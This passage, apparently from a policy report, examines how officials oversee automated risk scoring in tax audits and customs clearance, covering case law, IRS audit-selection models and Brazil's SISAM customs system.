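| They comprehensively review a sufficient number of cases drawn at random | In the loop for the cases drawn; the results also inform people above the loop | Errors that the software does not flag |
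| They review the cases that the system singles out | In the loop | Correct returns that the system flagged |
| They can select further cases themselves | On the loop | Errors that an official suspects and the software does not |
| They regularly review whether the system meets its objectives | Above the loop | Poor thresholds, outdated rules |

This is the most complete of the models compared here, because it does not rely on officials who see only flagged cases. However, the Code does not define what number of random checks is "sufficient", which leaves a lot to the administration. In the earlier example, 300 of the 9,600 unflagged returns were wrong, so a random check of 100 would find about three of them. That is enough to show that the software misses errors, but too few to estimate how many with any precision.

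Outsiders can't easily check the answer either, because section 88(5) forbids the administration to publish details of the system if doing so could jeopardise the consistency and lawfulness of taxation. Daly thinks this secrecy is probably unnecessary, because individuals can't easily change their residence or nationality to lower their scores, and the British tax authority publishes the basic risk factors for large businesses without apparent harm to tax collection. His argument is weaker for factors that taxpayers control, such as the size of a deduction. An authority could still publish the kinds of data it uses and withhold the thresholds.

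In its November 2021 ruling on eKasa, Slovakia's Constitutional Court started from the legislation rather than the official. eKasa sends data from cash registers to the tax authority, where an algorithm scores businesses for audit. According to Daly, the court accepted that the law provided for sending the data, but not for processing them by algorithm. Parliament had to authorise such processing clearly enough for people to know when and how it might affect them. The court also required safeguards that work in practice, which may require sufficient powers, money and means of control. The processing itself makes these safeguards necessary, even if no audit follows.

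The Slovak ruling mostly requires human-above-the-loop oversight, by a legislature that decides whether to permit the scoring and by supervisors who can control it. A tax authority could not have satisfied it by having an official approve each audit. The requirement is also broader than Article 22 because it covers non-personal data too. In principle it protects taxpayers whether or not they are selected for audit, but Daly found that neither legislation nor published guidance explained how the Slovak system works.

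The District Court of The Hague reasoned similarly in 2020 about SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting tax and social security fraud, relying on the right to private life. The legislation did not disclose the risk model or explain how particular facts raised or lowered a person's risk. People could not defend themselves against a risk report, and nobody, including a human reader of the reports, could verify whether the system discriminated.

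### The United Kingdom

British law is much more permissive about who or what may act. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 allows a computer to do what earlier tax legislation assigned to an officer, including opening an audit. Parliament passed it after conflicting rulings on whether automated notices were valid, although the Upper Tribunal had already held in *Rogers* (2019) that the older wording permitted them. Daly criticises the section for allowing such consequential decisions without explicit safeguards, since an audit can in some cases go back 20 years. The section also doesn't mention machine learning.

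Some safeguards come from data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. When a significant decision is solely automated, the authority must inform the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The Act drops the general prohibition on such decisions but keeps tighter restrictions on those that use sensitive data, such as health information.

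An official who clicks "approve" on 400 returns without opening any of them therefore should not count as meaningfully involved. But Parliament did not specify how long she must spend on a file or how often she must disagree. It also remains as arguable as under SCHUFA whether an audit is a significant decision. If an audit is not a significant decision, section 103 permits a computer to open it and the new safeguards don't apply.

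### Australia and the United States

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of Australia's Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision to waive interest on a tax debt. An officer of the Australian Taxation Office had entered details into a template, and the computer produced a letter telling Mr Pintarich that he could settle his debt with a lump sum that included the interest. He paid it, and the tax office later demanded further interest. Mr Pintarich lost because a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion mentally as well as express it, and the officer had never considered whether to waive the interest.

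The usual concern is that a computer will bind a taxpayer without any human thought, but here the lack of thought allowed the authority to disown its own letter. Justice Kerr dissented and warned that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with automation. His view is attractive from the taxpayer's side, since Mr Pintarich could not have known what went on in the officer's head. Legislation can avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the authority's own decision. Where it does not, an official who wants her letter to count has to consider its substance before she sends it. (Chatbot answers raise a related problem.)

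American federal policy is closer to the EU's AI Act, but it is an instruction to agencies rather than a statute. The US half of Rizzo and Hassan's comparison relies on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which has special rules for "high-impact" AI. These apply when a system's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

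For such uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and offer those affected a way to appeal. The memorandum does not require an official to approve each case, and agencies can waive individual requirements if they give written reasons. Whether the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, must meet these requirements for an audit score therefore depends largely on whether the score is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. SCHUFA left nearly the same question open in Europe, although in the United States the agency itself makes the initial determination.

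## How officials review risk scores in tax audit

Whether a score is the principal basis for an audit depends on what officials do after the software ranks the returns. In a field audit, an auditor questions the taxpayer and examines her books, and several people handle the case before anyone sends a bill. In a correspondence audit, which is conducted by post, software can open the case, write to the taxpayer and close the case with more tax to pay before any official looks at it.

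A field audit typically involves at least three officials. A tax authority could call any of them the human in the loop, but each sees different information and can correct different errors.

| Official | What she sees | What she can change | What she should record | When her review becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Ranked returns, sometimes without their scores | Which returns go to audit | Why she removed or added a return | She fills a quota from the top of the list |
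| Auditor | The return, any suggested issues, the books | The issues examined and the amount due | Each adjustment and the evidence for it | She checks only what the software suggested |
| Supervisor | The auditor's report and file | Whether the bill goes out as proposed | Her approval and any corrections | She reads only the total |

### Choosing the returns

Audit selection can vary widely within one agency, as it does at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The most detailed account is *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS.

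The IRS counted 1,617 potential large partnerships for tax year 2021 and used a model to search their returns for anomalies, such as unusually high expenses. It sent 150 returns to classification, where staff screen each return and decide what, if anything, to audit. The agency eventually selected 82 returns for audit, three of which came from outside the 150. Nearly half of the 150 (71 returns) were therefore dropped, so staff did not simply approve every return they were sent. The audits were still open when TIGTA reported, so it is unknown whether the IRS dropped the right returns. The selected partnerships had more than $10 billion in assets on average, so wrongly dropping even one return could be expensive. The IRS has also begun to review a sample of the returns in which the model found no risk, which gives it some chance of finding what the model missed.

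The IRS uses its Line Anomaly Recommender to find cases for new examiners among the returns of companies with assets of $10 million to $250 million. The tool estimates what each line of a return should contain, given the other lines, and scores the return by how far the reported figures differ from these estimates. The IRS then has classifiers assess the returns without showing them the scores, although automatic filters may do part of the sorting.

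Hiding the scores guards against the anchoring that Sterz and colleagues warn about, but a classifier who doesn't know which line looked odd may overlook it. She presumably knows that a model picked the return, so she may be suspicious of the return anyway. The IRS can't tell whether the design works, because it has no separate data on how these audits ended. Under an older model, nearly half of the corporate audits that closed in fiscal years 2015 to 2018 led to no change in the return.

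In an older example, Bulgaria's VAT selection made a much steeper cut, from 15,000 flagged returns to 500, and identified about 100 taxpayers involved in fraud. If each of those taxpayers filed one of the 500 returns, one return in five led to a fraudster. The other 14,500 returns had also been flagged, but these figures don't show how many of them were fraudulent. The official or second filter that makes such a cut has more influence over who faces an audit than the system that flagged the returns. Experiments in Senegal have tested whether inspectors make such choices better than a score does.

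### Choosing what to examine

In the United States, the IRS has scored individual returns since 1969 with a statistical formula called the Discriminant Index Function (DIF), which it bases on audits from a research programme. About 29% of the field audits that its small business division closed in fiscal year 2023 started with a DIF score. Returns go to classification in descending order of score. Human classifiers used to read them, but a machine-learning model now does this instead.

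The model learns from the current year's returns how the lines normally relate to each other. It calculates an expected amount for each line that the taxpayer filled in, and the lines that differ most from their expected amounts get the highest risk scores. An examiner then receives the return with the top three issues. She and her manager can drop any of them or add others, based on their own analysis.

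This change took a person out of the selection stage. Previously, a classifier could read a return with a high DIF score and conclude that nothing in it was worth auditing. Now the first person to read the return may be the examiner assigned to audit it. She can still reject all three issues, but an examiner who has already been assigned an audit is less likely to ask whether it should take place.

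IRS managers told TIGTA that they made the change because different classifiers reached different results on the same returns, and because classification took examiners away from auditing. The agency ran a controlled pilot before it switched. It then moved 14 classifiers to examination work, which it expects to add about $26.1 million a year in assessments, or nearly $1.9 million per person. That estimate measures the value of having 14 more people on audits, so it would be about the same even if the model chose issues no better than the classifiers had.

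The examiner's review becomes a formality if she treats the three suggested issues as the whole assignment. An agency can check for this by comparing the issues the model suggested with those examiners pursued, and then with the errors they found. TIGTA proposes such comparisons. If examiners repeatedly find no errors on a suggested issue, the IRS should refine the model to stop suggesting it. If they keep finding errors in a line the model does not cover, the IRS should add that line. The data exist because examiners list their adjustments by issue and amount when they close a case.

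However, audit results arrive too late to help in the same year. For tax year 2021, the first audits could start in October 2022, and most audits were unfinished when the model made its last run in February 2023. Learning from audits could also reproduce bias. Bloomberg Tax's *Week in Insights* objects that past IRS audits are not neutral data, citing research that found racial disparities in whom the agency audited. This objection applies less to comparing issues within returns than to a model that learns whom to select, but the comparison could still inherit some of the same bias.

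The IRS has also piloted a model to select individual returns for audit. In tests, it produced more additional tax per hour of examination, but a larger share of the audits ended without change. This is the same conflict between yield and precision as in the four hypothetical cases earlier. An examiner can't resolve it by reviewing returns one at a time, because someone has to decide how many fruitless audits the extra tax is worth. By the time of TIGTA's audit, the IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model.

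### The examination and the bill

The auditor is the official best placed to correct the software because she has evidence that it lacked, such as a contract of sale that would show whether the restaurant changed hands in June. The IRS's classification model also doesn't explicitly calculate how much tax is missing, so the auditor has to work that out from the books. Unlike the auditors in the IMF's scenario, she isn't given a suggested total that she might accept too readily.

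The supervisor works mainly from the auditor's file. She can send a case back if an adjustment lacks evidence or rests on a misreading of the law, but she cannot easily notice an error in a part of the return that the auditor did not examine. In the United States, section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code requires the immediate supervisor to approve many penalties personally and in writing. It exempts penalties that software calculates automatically, so some penalties may be imposed without any person reviewing them.

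A supervisor's signature doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain the decision. In a paper for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, Kunal Nathwani argues that an officer reviewing an opaque model's result can only reverse-engineer it, so the explanation she gives the taxpayer may not match how the model reached it. This is a serious problem for audit selection, where the score may be the only reason for choosing someone. It matters less for a bill that follows a proper audit, because the auditor can justify the bill from the taxpayer's books without mentioning the score.

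### Audits by post

A correspondence audit can skip most of these steps. The IRS uses software called Automated Correspondence Exam (ACE) to process certain cases, including some that concern the Earned Income Tax Credit, a credit for people on low to moderate earnings. If the taxpayer doesn't reply by the deadlines, ACE takes the case from creation through the statutory notice, which formally sets out the extra tax, to closing. According to the IRS manual, examiner involvement in these cases is "eliminated entirely". An older copy of the manual, IRS's *Part 4. Examining Process*, makes an exception for cases that drop out of the automatic process.

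The IRS might ask a mother to prove that her son lives with her, but send the letter to a flat she left in March. If she doesn't answer, the case closes after an automated waiting period, and she loses her credit without an examiner ever considering whether her son lives with her.

If the mother does reply, an examiner has to review what she sent, using the procedures in IRS's *General Case Development and Resolution* (2026). The IRS earlier told the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the agency that represents taxpayers, that staff had to telephone a taxpayer if her documents were insufficient and an audit report had already been sent. An examiner may therefore review the mother's case carefully once, between two automated stages, because after the reply has been considered the case can usually return to ACE for any remaining waiting and closing.

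The IRS defends the programme by saying that it chooses returns and issues suited to an audit by post. A practical argument for leaving unanswered cases to software is that an examiner would find the same return and the same unanswered letter. But she might also notice that the post office had returned the letter, or that the taxpayer had proved the same claim a year earlier. A taxpayer may stay silent because she accepts the bill, doesn't understand the letter or never got it. Software that treats all three cases the same way is likely to make most of its mistakes with people who struggle with official letters.

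The taxpayer, rather than an official, has to notice the mistake, as with the automated bills that Article 22 can permit. This falls short of the standard in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, where the National Taxpayers Union, an American advocacy group, calls for human review before any enforcement action. A notice of extra tax would normally count as an enforcement action.

*Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (Shaikh, 2025) reports a much more reassuring statement from the IRS, that a human examiner reviews every case selected by AI. This may be consistent with the manual, since ordinary rules rather than AI may have selected the cases that ACE closes without an examiner. If so, the IRS statement would be accurate but would not help the mother.

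If a return disagrees with what a bank or an employer has reported, the IRS can send an automated letter about the difference through its Automated Underreporter programme. Under the IRS manual for that programme, this contact is not an examination. A restaurant owner whose declared sales were lower than her reported card receipts could therefore receive a demand for more tax without appearing in the audit statistics.

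### Decisions that need little judgment

Leaving people out of a decision is easier to justify when it requires little judgement. The Institute for Fiscal Studies paper divides the powers of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) on this basis. Checking whether a return has arrived or correcting a sum is mechanical, while opening an enquiry into a return or deciding that a figure is wrong requires an officer to weigh the facts.

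Fixed rules determine late-filing penalties at first. HMRC charges £100 as soon as a British income tax return is late, then £10 a day for 90 days after the third month. After six months it adds £300 or 5% of the tax due, whichever is higher, so the total just after six months is at least £1,300. After 12 months the case needs an officer, because the charge also depends on whether the taxpayer deliberately withheld information, and HMRC has some discretion to reduce it if she discloses what she withheld. Even the earlier charges can be unfair to someone who spent those months in hospital, but she has to tell HMRC.

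HMRC has long used software to help with decisions that need judgment. Its Connect system, which it developed in 2010 with the defence company BAE Systems, cross-checks taxpayers' figures against other data and looks for hidden links between people and organisations. As long as an officer uses such findings to make up her own mind, she remains the primary decision-maker. Nathwani worries that a model could take over this role without anyone openly deciding that it should. The British government's existing codes on AI don't give taxpayers rights they can enforce in court, so he recommends either tax-specific legislation or a binding HMRC charter.

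Most of the safeguards in the Institute for Fiscal Studies paper are tasks for people above the loop. HMRC would have to test a model before using it, continue testing alongside the live system for a transition period, retrain it at set intervals and audit it every year, including its effects on under-represented taxpayers. The law or charter would also list uses of AI that are never allowed. HMRC would have to tell a taxpayer when AI had made a decision directly affecting her and explain the outcome in her case. This could help her more than an officer approving the decision without telling her, because she would know there was something to question. But Nathwani's own objection about reverse-engineering would apply to the explanation unless HMRC chose models that it could explain.

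France's search for undeclared swimming pools requires some simple judgment from officials. Software compares aerial photographs with property records, because a pool can raise the owner's property tax. In 2022, the French press reported an error rate of about 30%, and said the software had classified solar panels, among other objects, as pools. If 30% of the flagged pools were errors, automatically billing 1,000 owners would have meant about 300 false bills. The tax administration instead has officials check the detections before it taxes anyone.

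This check is much easier than reviewing an audit score, because the official can look at the photograph and often see the mistake instead of guessing why a model gave a return a high score. The owner still needs a chance to reply, because the photograph doesn't show everything, such as whether the owner has already dismantled the pool.

### The IRS's rules for audit software

In its AI policy adopted on 10 February, the IRS (2026) presumes that AI is high-impact if it informs or influences whether a taxpayer is audited or which parts of the return the audit covers. High-impact AI is subject to the safeguards in memorandum M-25-21. Neither the policy nor the memorandum requires a person to approve each selection.

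The official responsible for a system can rebut the presumption by showing that its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. Having a human in the loop could therefore weaken the other safeguards, because the official might argue that a human classifier chooses the returns and the score only informs that choice. If the argument succeeds, the system is exempt from the mandatory testing and monitoring that could have shown whether the classifier was doing more than approving the list. The IRS policy partly guards against this by requiring the official to document the claim, a team of experts from several parts of the agency to review it, and a senior board to make the final decision. The team and the board should find the claim more convincing for corporate returns, where classifiers don't see the scores, than for a list that arrives in ranked order.

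The AI policy also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If ACE works that way, the policy doesn't cover the system that involves examiners least, though it would still cover any learned model that chose ACE's cases. It is also unclear whether the presumption covers letters about mismatched data, because it refers to audits and the IRS doesn't classify those letters as audits.

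The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the IRS uses AI in compliance and fraud detection. In June 2025 the IRS had 43 such uses, 18 of them in operation. In most, the AI provides a score or recommendation, and an official reviews it and decides whether to pursue the case. Outsiders can check little of this because the IRS withheld 65 of its 126 AI uses of all kinds from the public inventory, either as sensitive or as exempt research. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports that no IRS entry in the new inventory the Treasury published in January 2026 contains the word "enforcement", though one listed tool flags possible fraud for a person to review.

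The team that governs AI at the IRS lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025, according to GAO. That March, the IRS suspended its central reviews of AI uses, and expert review of high-impact systems resumed only with the new policy in 2026. Incomplete documentation makes such losses worse, and FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* covers an earlier GAO finding that the agency had not finished documenting the models that select returns for its research audits.

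GAO also found that the IRS had built a model to select returns for research, and that two other units now use it to select taxpayers for ordinary audits. A single inventory entry covered all three uses. IRS officials thought this was reasonable because the uses had a similar goal, but GAO wanted separate entries because each use might carry different risks. GAO's argument is stronger because research audits are meant to measure errors across the population, while enforcement audits are meant to find them, so a reviewer would need different grounds for removing a return from each list.

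More basically, the IRS can't readily show whether its models select audits better than the methods they replaced. TIGTA found that the agency had tested the models before deployment but had no adequate process for evaluating them afterwards. The IRS agreed to measure the models' performance, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. Its officials told GAO that with fewer enforcement staff it will carry out fewer audits, so it may lack the data to retrain the models when a new tax law changes how people file.

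## How automated customs clearance is supervised

Customs has less time than a tax authority to correct its software's mistakes, because a wrongly released container may be impossible to recover by the time an officer sees its papers. Officers can't hold every shipment until they are sure about it, because fish would spoil and factories would run out of parts. They therefore work mostly on the few shipments that the software holds.

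### What each channel amounts to

Suppose an importer declares a container of rubber shoes from Vietnam, worth €40,000. The risk engine, the part of the customs software that applies the rules and scores, assigns the shipment to a channel.

| Stage | What happens to the shoes | Position of officials | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Software releases them | Above the loop, or on the loop if an officer can stop the shipment before it leaves | Any error that the engine did not flag |
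| Yellow | An officer reads the invoice and certificates, then decides on release | In the loop | Goods that differ from tidy paperwork |
| Red | An officer also opens the container | In the loop | A false price or origin that the shoes don't reveal |
| Post-clearance audit | Auditors examine the importer's records | In the loop for any extra duty | Goods that have gone and firms that have closed |

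(Brazil has a fourth, grey channel for suspected fraud, in which officers also investigate the declared price.)

In the yellow and red channels, an officer is in the loop for releasing the shoes but not for holding them, which the software decides. If she finds nothing wrong, the importer has still lost three days. He can complain about the delay, but he has no reason to report it when the software wrongly releases leather shoes on which he owed a higher duty. Customs therefore hears much more about unnecessary inspections than about bad releases.

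Customs administrations clear most shipments without opening them. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a fraud-detection model, compares physical inspection rates in 90 countries. About 40% of the countries inspect fewer than 5% of shipments, and about 60% inspect fewer than 10%.

Some administrations let officers change a shipment's channel. Wrongly stopping a green shipment delays the importer, but wrongly releasing a red one may let in contraband, and a smuggler would pay an officer to do it. It makes sense to let any officer choose a stricter channel but to require a second signature for a lighter one. The WCO's call for an integrity policy around human validation matters most when officers move shipments to a lighter channel.

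### Correcting a release afterwards

A post-clearance audit gives customs another chance to correct the shoe declaration. Auditors can compare the declared €40,000 with bank transfers and sales records, which an officer at the port seldom has time to obtain. They can also look for patterns across shipments. A price 5% too low may look like a discount in one shipment, but a discount is a less plausible explanation when the same gap appears in 60 consecutive shipments.

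An audit after release can recover unpaid duty if the importer still exists and has money, but it can't recover unsafe toys that parents have already bought. An administration can therefore reasonably release shoes of doubtful value and audit the importer later, but it needs to stop suspected explosives at the port. People above the loop have to build that distinction into the rules, because an auditor can't act on it after the goods have gone.

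Audits are also a weaker check on the risk engine if the engine's own scores select the cases. Jambeiro Filho, Coutinho and Morgero (2024), in *How Brazil transformed Customs control through artificial intelligence and other technologies*, explain that audit teams can group risk reports from SISAM, Brazil's machine-learning system for import declarations, by company or tariff code, which helps them find importers with many suspicious declarations. But an importer who received low scores at the port is likely to be passed over again unless auditors also use other information or select some cases at random.

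The engine also has to learn from what auditors find. For years, SISAM learned from declarations that officers corrected during clearance but not from infractions that they found afterwards. A later finding produced a separate notice and left the declaration unchanged, so it didn't improve SISAM's future scores. By October 2024, Brazilian customs had connected the systems through what it calls virtual rectifications, which add the correction to SISAM's data without changing the official declaration.

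### European and international rules

Article 46 of the European Union's Union Customs Code requires customs controls other than random checks to be based primarily on risk analysis that uses electronic data processing. It does not require an officer to approve the channel assigned to each declaration. It allows random checks but sets no minimum number, so, like the German tax rule on "sufficient" random cases, it lets the administration decide how many to carry out.

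Article 48 lets customs verify the declaration and examine the importer's accounts after the goods are released. Article 103 generally gives the authorities three years to notify an importer of a customs debt, or five to ten years if the conduct could have led to criminal proceedings. That is a reasonable period for correcting a price, but checks made after release come too late to stop a dangerous product.

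In May 2023 the European Commission proposed moving much of the risk analysis to EU level. A new EU customs authority would analyse data from all member states in a shared hub and recommend controls to national authorities. The European Parliament adopted its position in March 2024 and the Council in June 2025, ahead of negotiations on the final text. Under the proposal, a national officer could still be in the loop for releasing a held container, while people elsewhere supervised the analysis that led to the hold. Central analysis would make it harder for importers to seek out a lenient port, but a faulty rule could affect all member states at once.

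The WCO's revised Kyoto Convention, an international agreement on customs procedures, also requires audit-based controls and the use of risk analysis to decide which goods to examine. The WCO's 2026 description of officers who validate AI recommendations fits the yellow and red channels much better than the green one, where there may be neither a recommendation from the software nor an officer checking.

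### How SISAM calculates what an inspection is worth

SISAM, which Brazil has used since August 2014, analyses every import declaration item by item. Its developers have described it in unusual detail. According to Coutinho and Jambeiro Filho (2018), in *Brazil's new integrated risk management solutions*, it estimates the probability of about 30 types of error, including wrong tariff codes, false countries of origin and missing import licences.

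The system learns from inspected declarations by comparing the importer's original version with the one that officers corrected. It also learns from uninspected declarations what importers and suppliers normally trade. When it assesses an importer, it ignores that importer's own uninspected declarations. Otherwise, a firm that declared leather shoes as rubber 200 times without an inspection would teach the system to treat those declarations as normal.

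For each field that could be wrong, SISAM estimates the probability of every possible correct value and works out the consequences. In simplified form:

expected return = sum of (probability of each correction × its value to customs)

An importer declares 10% duty on a hypothetical shipment of shoes worth R$100,000. There is a 20% chance that the correct code carries 20% duty. Correcting the code would then bring in another R$10,000, so this possibility adds R$2,000 to the expected return from an inspection. There is also a 10% chance that the code is wrong but the tax is unaffected. Customs headquarters assigns such errors a monetary value, and if that value is R$1,000, this possibility adds R$100. The expected return from the inspection is R$2,100, before the cost of the officer's time.

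Jambeiro Filho (2015), in *Inteligência Artificial no Sistema de Seleção Aduaneira por Aprendizado de Máquina*, notes that headquarters can change these assigned values. This is an example of control from above the loop. If managers raised the value of a missing health permit from R$1,000 to R$20,000, medicines would move up every officer's list without any officer having reassessed a shipment.

SISAM shows the expected loss to customs in a separate column. If there is a 5% chance that the shoes should have carried only 6% duty, and the importer would then have overpaid by R$4,000, the expected loss is R$200. Jambeiro Filho leaves the officer to decide whether to correct such cases. An officer who sorts her list by expected return will seldom reach them, so the system helps importers who overpay less than it helps the treasury.

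### What Brazilian officers do with the results

Officers use SISAM at two points. Some look through the declarations registered at their customs unit and can redirect a shipment before it leaves, which puts them on the loop for releases. In 2015, some units received more than 10,000 items a day, and officers usually had time to redirect only about 1%. An officer who tried to read 10,000 items in eight hours would have less than three seconds for each, so the order of the list largely determines which items officers see.

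Other officers handle the shipments that customs has already held. Since 2006, they have had to check only the part of the declaration that caused the hold. They may choose whether to check the rest, and SISAM helps them make that choice. If a declaration lists 200 items, an officer might examine the 40 with the highest probability of error instead of working down the list until time runs out.

When a customs officer moves the mouse over a score, SISAM displays its reasons in plain Portuguese. In one case, an importer had declared tungsten carbide. The system estimated a 92.46% probability that the code was wrong and suggested the code for tungsten powder instead. The explanation cited the importer's usual purchases, earlier confusion between the two codes, the manufacturer, and the description of the goods, which mentioned tungsten powder but not carbide.

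Jambeiro Filho accepts that the code might still have been right and the description incomplete. The description also included a reference number beginning with "WC", the chemical formula for tungsten carbide. This may be a coincidence, but an officer who noticed it could ask for the manufacturer's data sheet before changing anything. An explanation that lists only reasons for suspicion would not prompt her to ask.

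Explanations made officers more willing to use the system. Coutinho and Jambeiro Filho report that early presentations met more resistance than excitement, even though tests had already shown good results, and that attitudes changed once officers could read the system's reasoning. The explanations are fluent enough that new users sometimes think a person wrote them. But greater willingness to use the system doesn't show that officers became better at rejecting wrong suggestions, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong score could make automation bias worse.

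By 2018, officers based 30% of their decisions to check a transaction on SISAM's suggestions. They made the final decision, and the other 70% of checks had other grounds, so they were not simply following the software. The figure does not show how many suggestions they rejected or whether they were right to reject them.

It is less clear whether SISAM ever selects shipments by itself. *The use of artificial intelligence in tax auditaction and algorithmic opacity* (Cunha, Stamile and Grupenmacher, 2024) states that it can, citing Jambeiro Filho's 2015 account, which describes the function as built but not yet in use. It would select shipments by lottery, giving those with a higher expected return a higher chance of selection, so that no importer could learn to stay safely below a threshold. In their 2024 article, Jambeiro Filho and his co-authors write that people review all decisions made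 by these systems. Even if they do, that doesn't mean an officer reads every declaration. In the data that SISAM learned from in 2015, 88% of declarations had gone through the green channel.

Importers don't see the officers' explanations. Cunha and colleagues start from the hypothesis that incomplete transparency does not in itself violate taxpayers' rights, because inspection criteria need some secrecy. The case for secrecy is stronger in customs than in income tax, because a firm that files 200 import declarations can vary one entry at a time and see which inspection channel each declaration is assigned to, while someone who files one tax return a year can't learn much about how it is scored. But an officer who changes a tariff code can justify the change from the goods and the tariff, without revealing why the software selected the shipment.

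### How well SISAM performed in tests

Jambeiro Filho tested SISAM on 624,517 items from declarations that officers had already checked. He kept these items out of the training data, ranked them by the software's estimated probability of error, and counted how many of the known errors appeared near the top.

| Share of items checked, highest probability first | Wrong tariff codes found | Wrong origins found | Licensing errors found |
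|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 25% | 51% |
| 5% | 52% | 52% | 63% |
| 10% | 66% | 75% | 71% |
| 20% | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| 50% | 96% | 95% | 96% |

SISAM found wrong tariff codes far more often than random selection would have. Just under 1% of the items in the sample (6,007) had a wrong code, compared with about 21% of the items in the 1% that SISAM ranked highest. Nearly four in five codes in that top group were right, so officers still had many selections to reject. SISAM's first suggestion for the correct code was right 40% of the time, and the right code was among its first five suggestions 65% of the time.

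The test has an important limit, which Jambeiro Filho partly acknowledges. It excluded the green channel because nobody knew the true results there. The percentages therefore cover only errors that officers found in shipments selected for inspection, and can't show what share of all errors SISAM would find. The test also compared SISAM only with random selection. An experienced officer working without SISAM would presumably do better than random selection, but the test doesn't measure by how much.

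### Letting officers add their own alerts

A customs officer may know things that declarations don't contain, for instance that a supplier's "rubber" shoes smell of leather. Two rule-based systems let Brazilian officers use this knowledge.

ANIITA began in 2011 at the Uruguaiana border checkpoint, where officers had to consult at least seven systems to assess one declaration. It puts the main information and SISAM's results on a single screen. It also compares import declarations with the matching export declarations from other members of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and can reveal that the same goods left Argentina under a different tariff code.

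Officers can write their own rules in ANIITA, such as an alert for shoes from a particular supplier, and share them across the organisation. Some are authorised to create rules that apply nationally at once. An officer who writes such a rule is working above the loop, even if her job is to clear individual shipments. Sharing rules this way quickly spreads local knowledge, but also mistakes and prejudices. A national rule therefore needs a named owner and a set date for reviewing its results.

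PATROA, which started in December 2017, checks transactions as soon as importers register them, whereas ANIITA applied its rules when an officer opened it. PATROA can get more detail from ANIITA and SISAM, then alert an officer by email or phone message, and the officer can stop the shipment immediately. This is on-the-loop oversight, with alerts so that officers don't have to watch a queue all day. For less urgent cases, PATROA collects information on related transactions and produces a report later.

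The three systems partly make up for each other's weaknesses. SISAM can find combinations that no officer would have thought of, while an officer can write a rule for a new type of fraud before there are enough examples for SISAM to learn from. But if neither the rules nor the scores flag a shipment, PATROA sends no alert, so officers can't tell from the lack of an alert whether the shipment is legitimate or the fraud is new.

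### Models that predict both fraud and revenue

A customs office that inspects few shipments has few confirmed results to learn from. Singh and colleagues' model, GraphFC, also uses uninspected transactions. It connects transactions that share an importer or a tariff code, so it can assess a shoe shipment using the importer's other shipments and other firms' shoe shipments. The model first learns general patterns from all transactions. It then uses the inspected ones to learn to predict each shipment's probability of fraud and the extra revenue an inspection would bring in.

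During this training, the software reduces a combined error:

total error = error in predicting fraud + α × error in predicting revenue

(The full formula also has a term that keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely.) A larger α gives more weight to predicting revenue correctly. α can affect which shipments officers open, so managers should know who chose its value and why.

Singh and colleagues tested GraphFC on past imports from three unnamed countries, looking only at undervaluation. They compared it with DATE, an earlier model that the WCO had released. The table shows what each would have found if officers had inspected the 5% of transactions it ranked highest.

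| Country | Frauds found, DATE | Frauds found, GraphFC | Revenue found, DATE | Revenue found, GraphFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.9% | 11.8% | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| B | 11.5% | 40.5% | 21.0% | 30.4% |
| C | 24.9% | 28.2% | 38.0% | 44.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 252% in frauds found comes from country B, where revenue rose by only about 45%, so many of the additional frauds must have been small. One variant of GraphFC found fewer frauds in country B (36.2%) but more revenue (33.4%). An administration would prefer the variant if it mainly wants money, or the main version if it wants to deter as many cheats as possible. In country A, the main version did slightly worse than DATE, so an administration should test such a model on its own data before buying it.

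Results in live use could also be worse than these. To imitate an office that inspects 5% of shipments, the researchers kept the inspection results for a random 5% of the training transactions and hid the rest. Real officers inspect shipments that already look suspicious, so a real model would learn from a less representative sample. Officers would also need to know whether a high score came from the importer's own record or from other firms that trade in the same goods, because an honest newcomer to a trade where fraud is common should be treated differently from a repeat offender.

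### Reading cargo scans

Customs uses scanners to see inside containers without opening them, and officers or software read the images. An officer who reads only the images that the software flags can dismiss false alarms but never sees what the software missed. If she reads every image, she could in principle find those misses too, although her attention may fade after hundreds of ordinary containers. She may also look less carefully at images that the software has marked as clear. Hiding the software's result until she has recorded her own would reduce that risk but save less time.

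Brazil's AJNA system, first used at the port of Santos, collects scanner images and can detect cargo in containers that should be empty. An officer can easily verify such an alert by checking whether the image shows cargo. Checking a tariff code from an image is much harder because there are more than 10,000 codes, many goods look alike on an X-ray, and the scanners view mixed loads from a single angle.

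Brazilian customs and a start-up were developing X-Class for that task in 2024. SISAM would first reduce the possible codes to a handful, and X-Class would then rule out those that don't match the image. This should make the problem manageable, but it makes the image check less independent, because X-Class can't choose the true code if SISAM leaves it off the short list.

Brazilian customs has tried checking parcels and luggage with Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model that can answer questions about images. An officer might ask whether a suitcase contains drugs, or whether a package contains something like a bird's skeleton. By October 2024, customs had tested only questions about particular items, not whether Gemini could detect that a parcel's contents differed from their description. Jambeiro Filho and colleagues call the early results promising but give no error rates. The officer's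 choice of question also matters, because Gemini may correctly answer a question about drugs without mentioning a pistol beside them.

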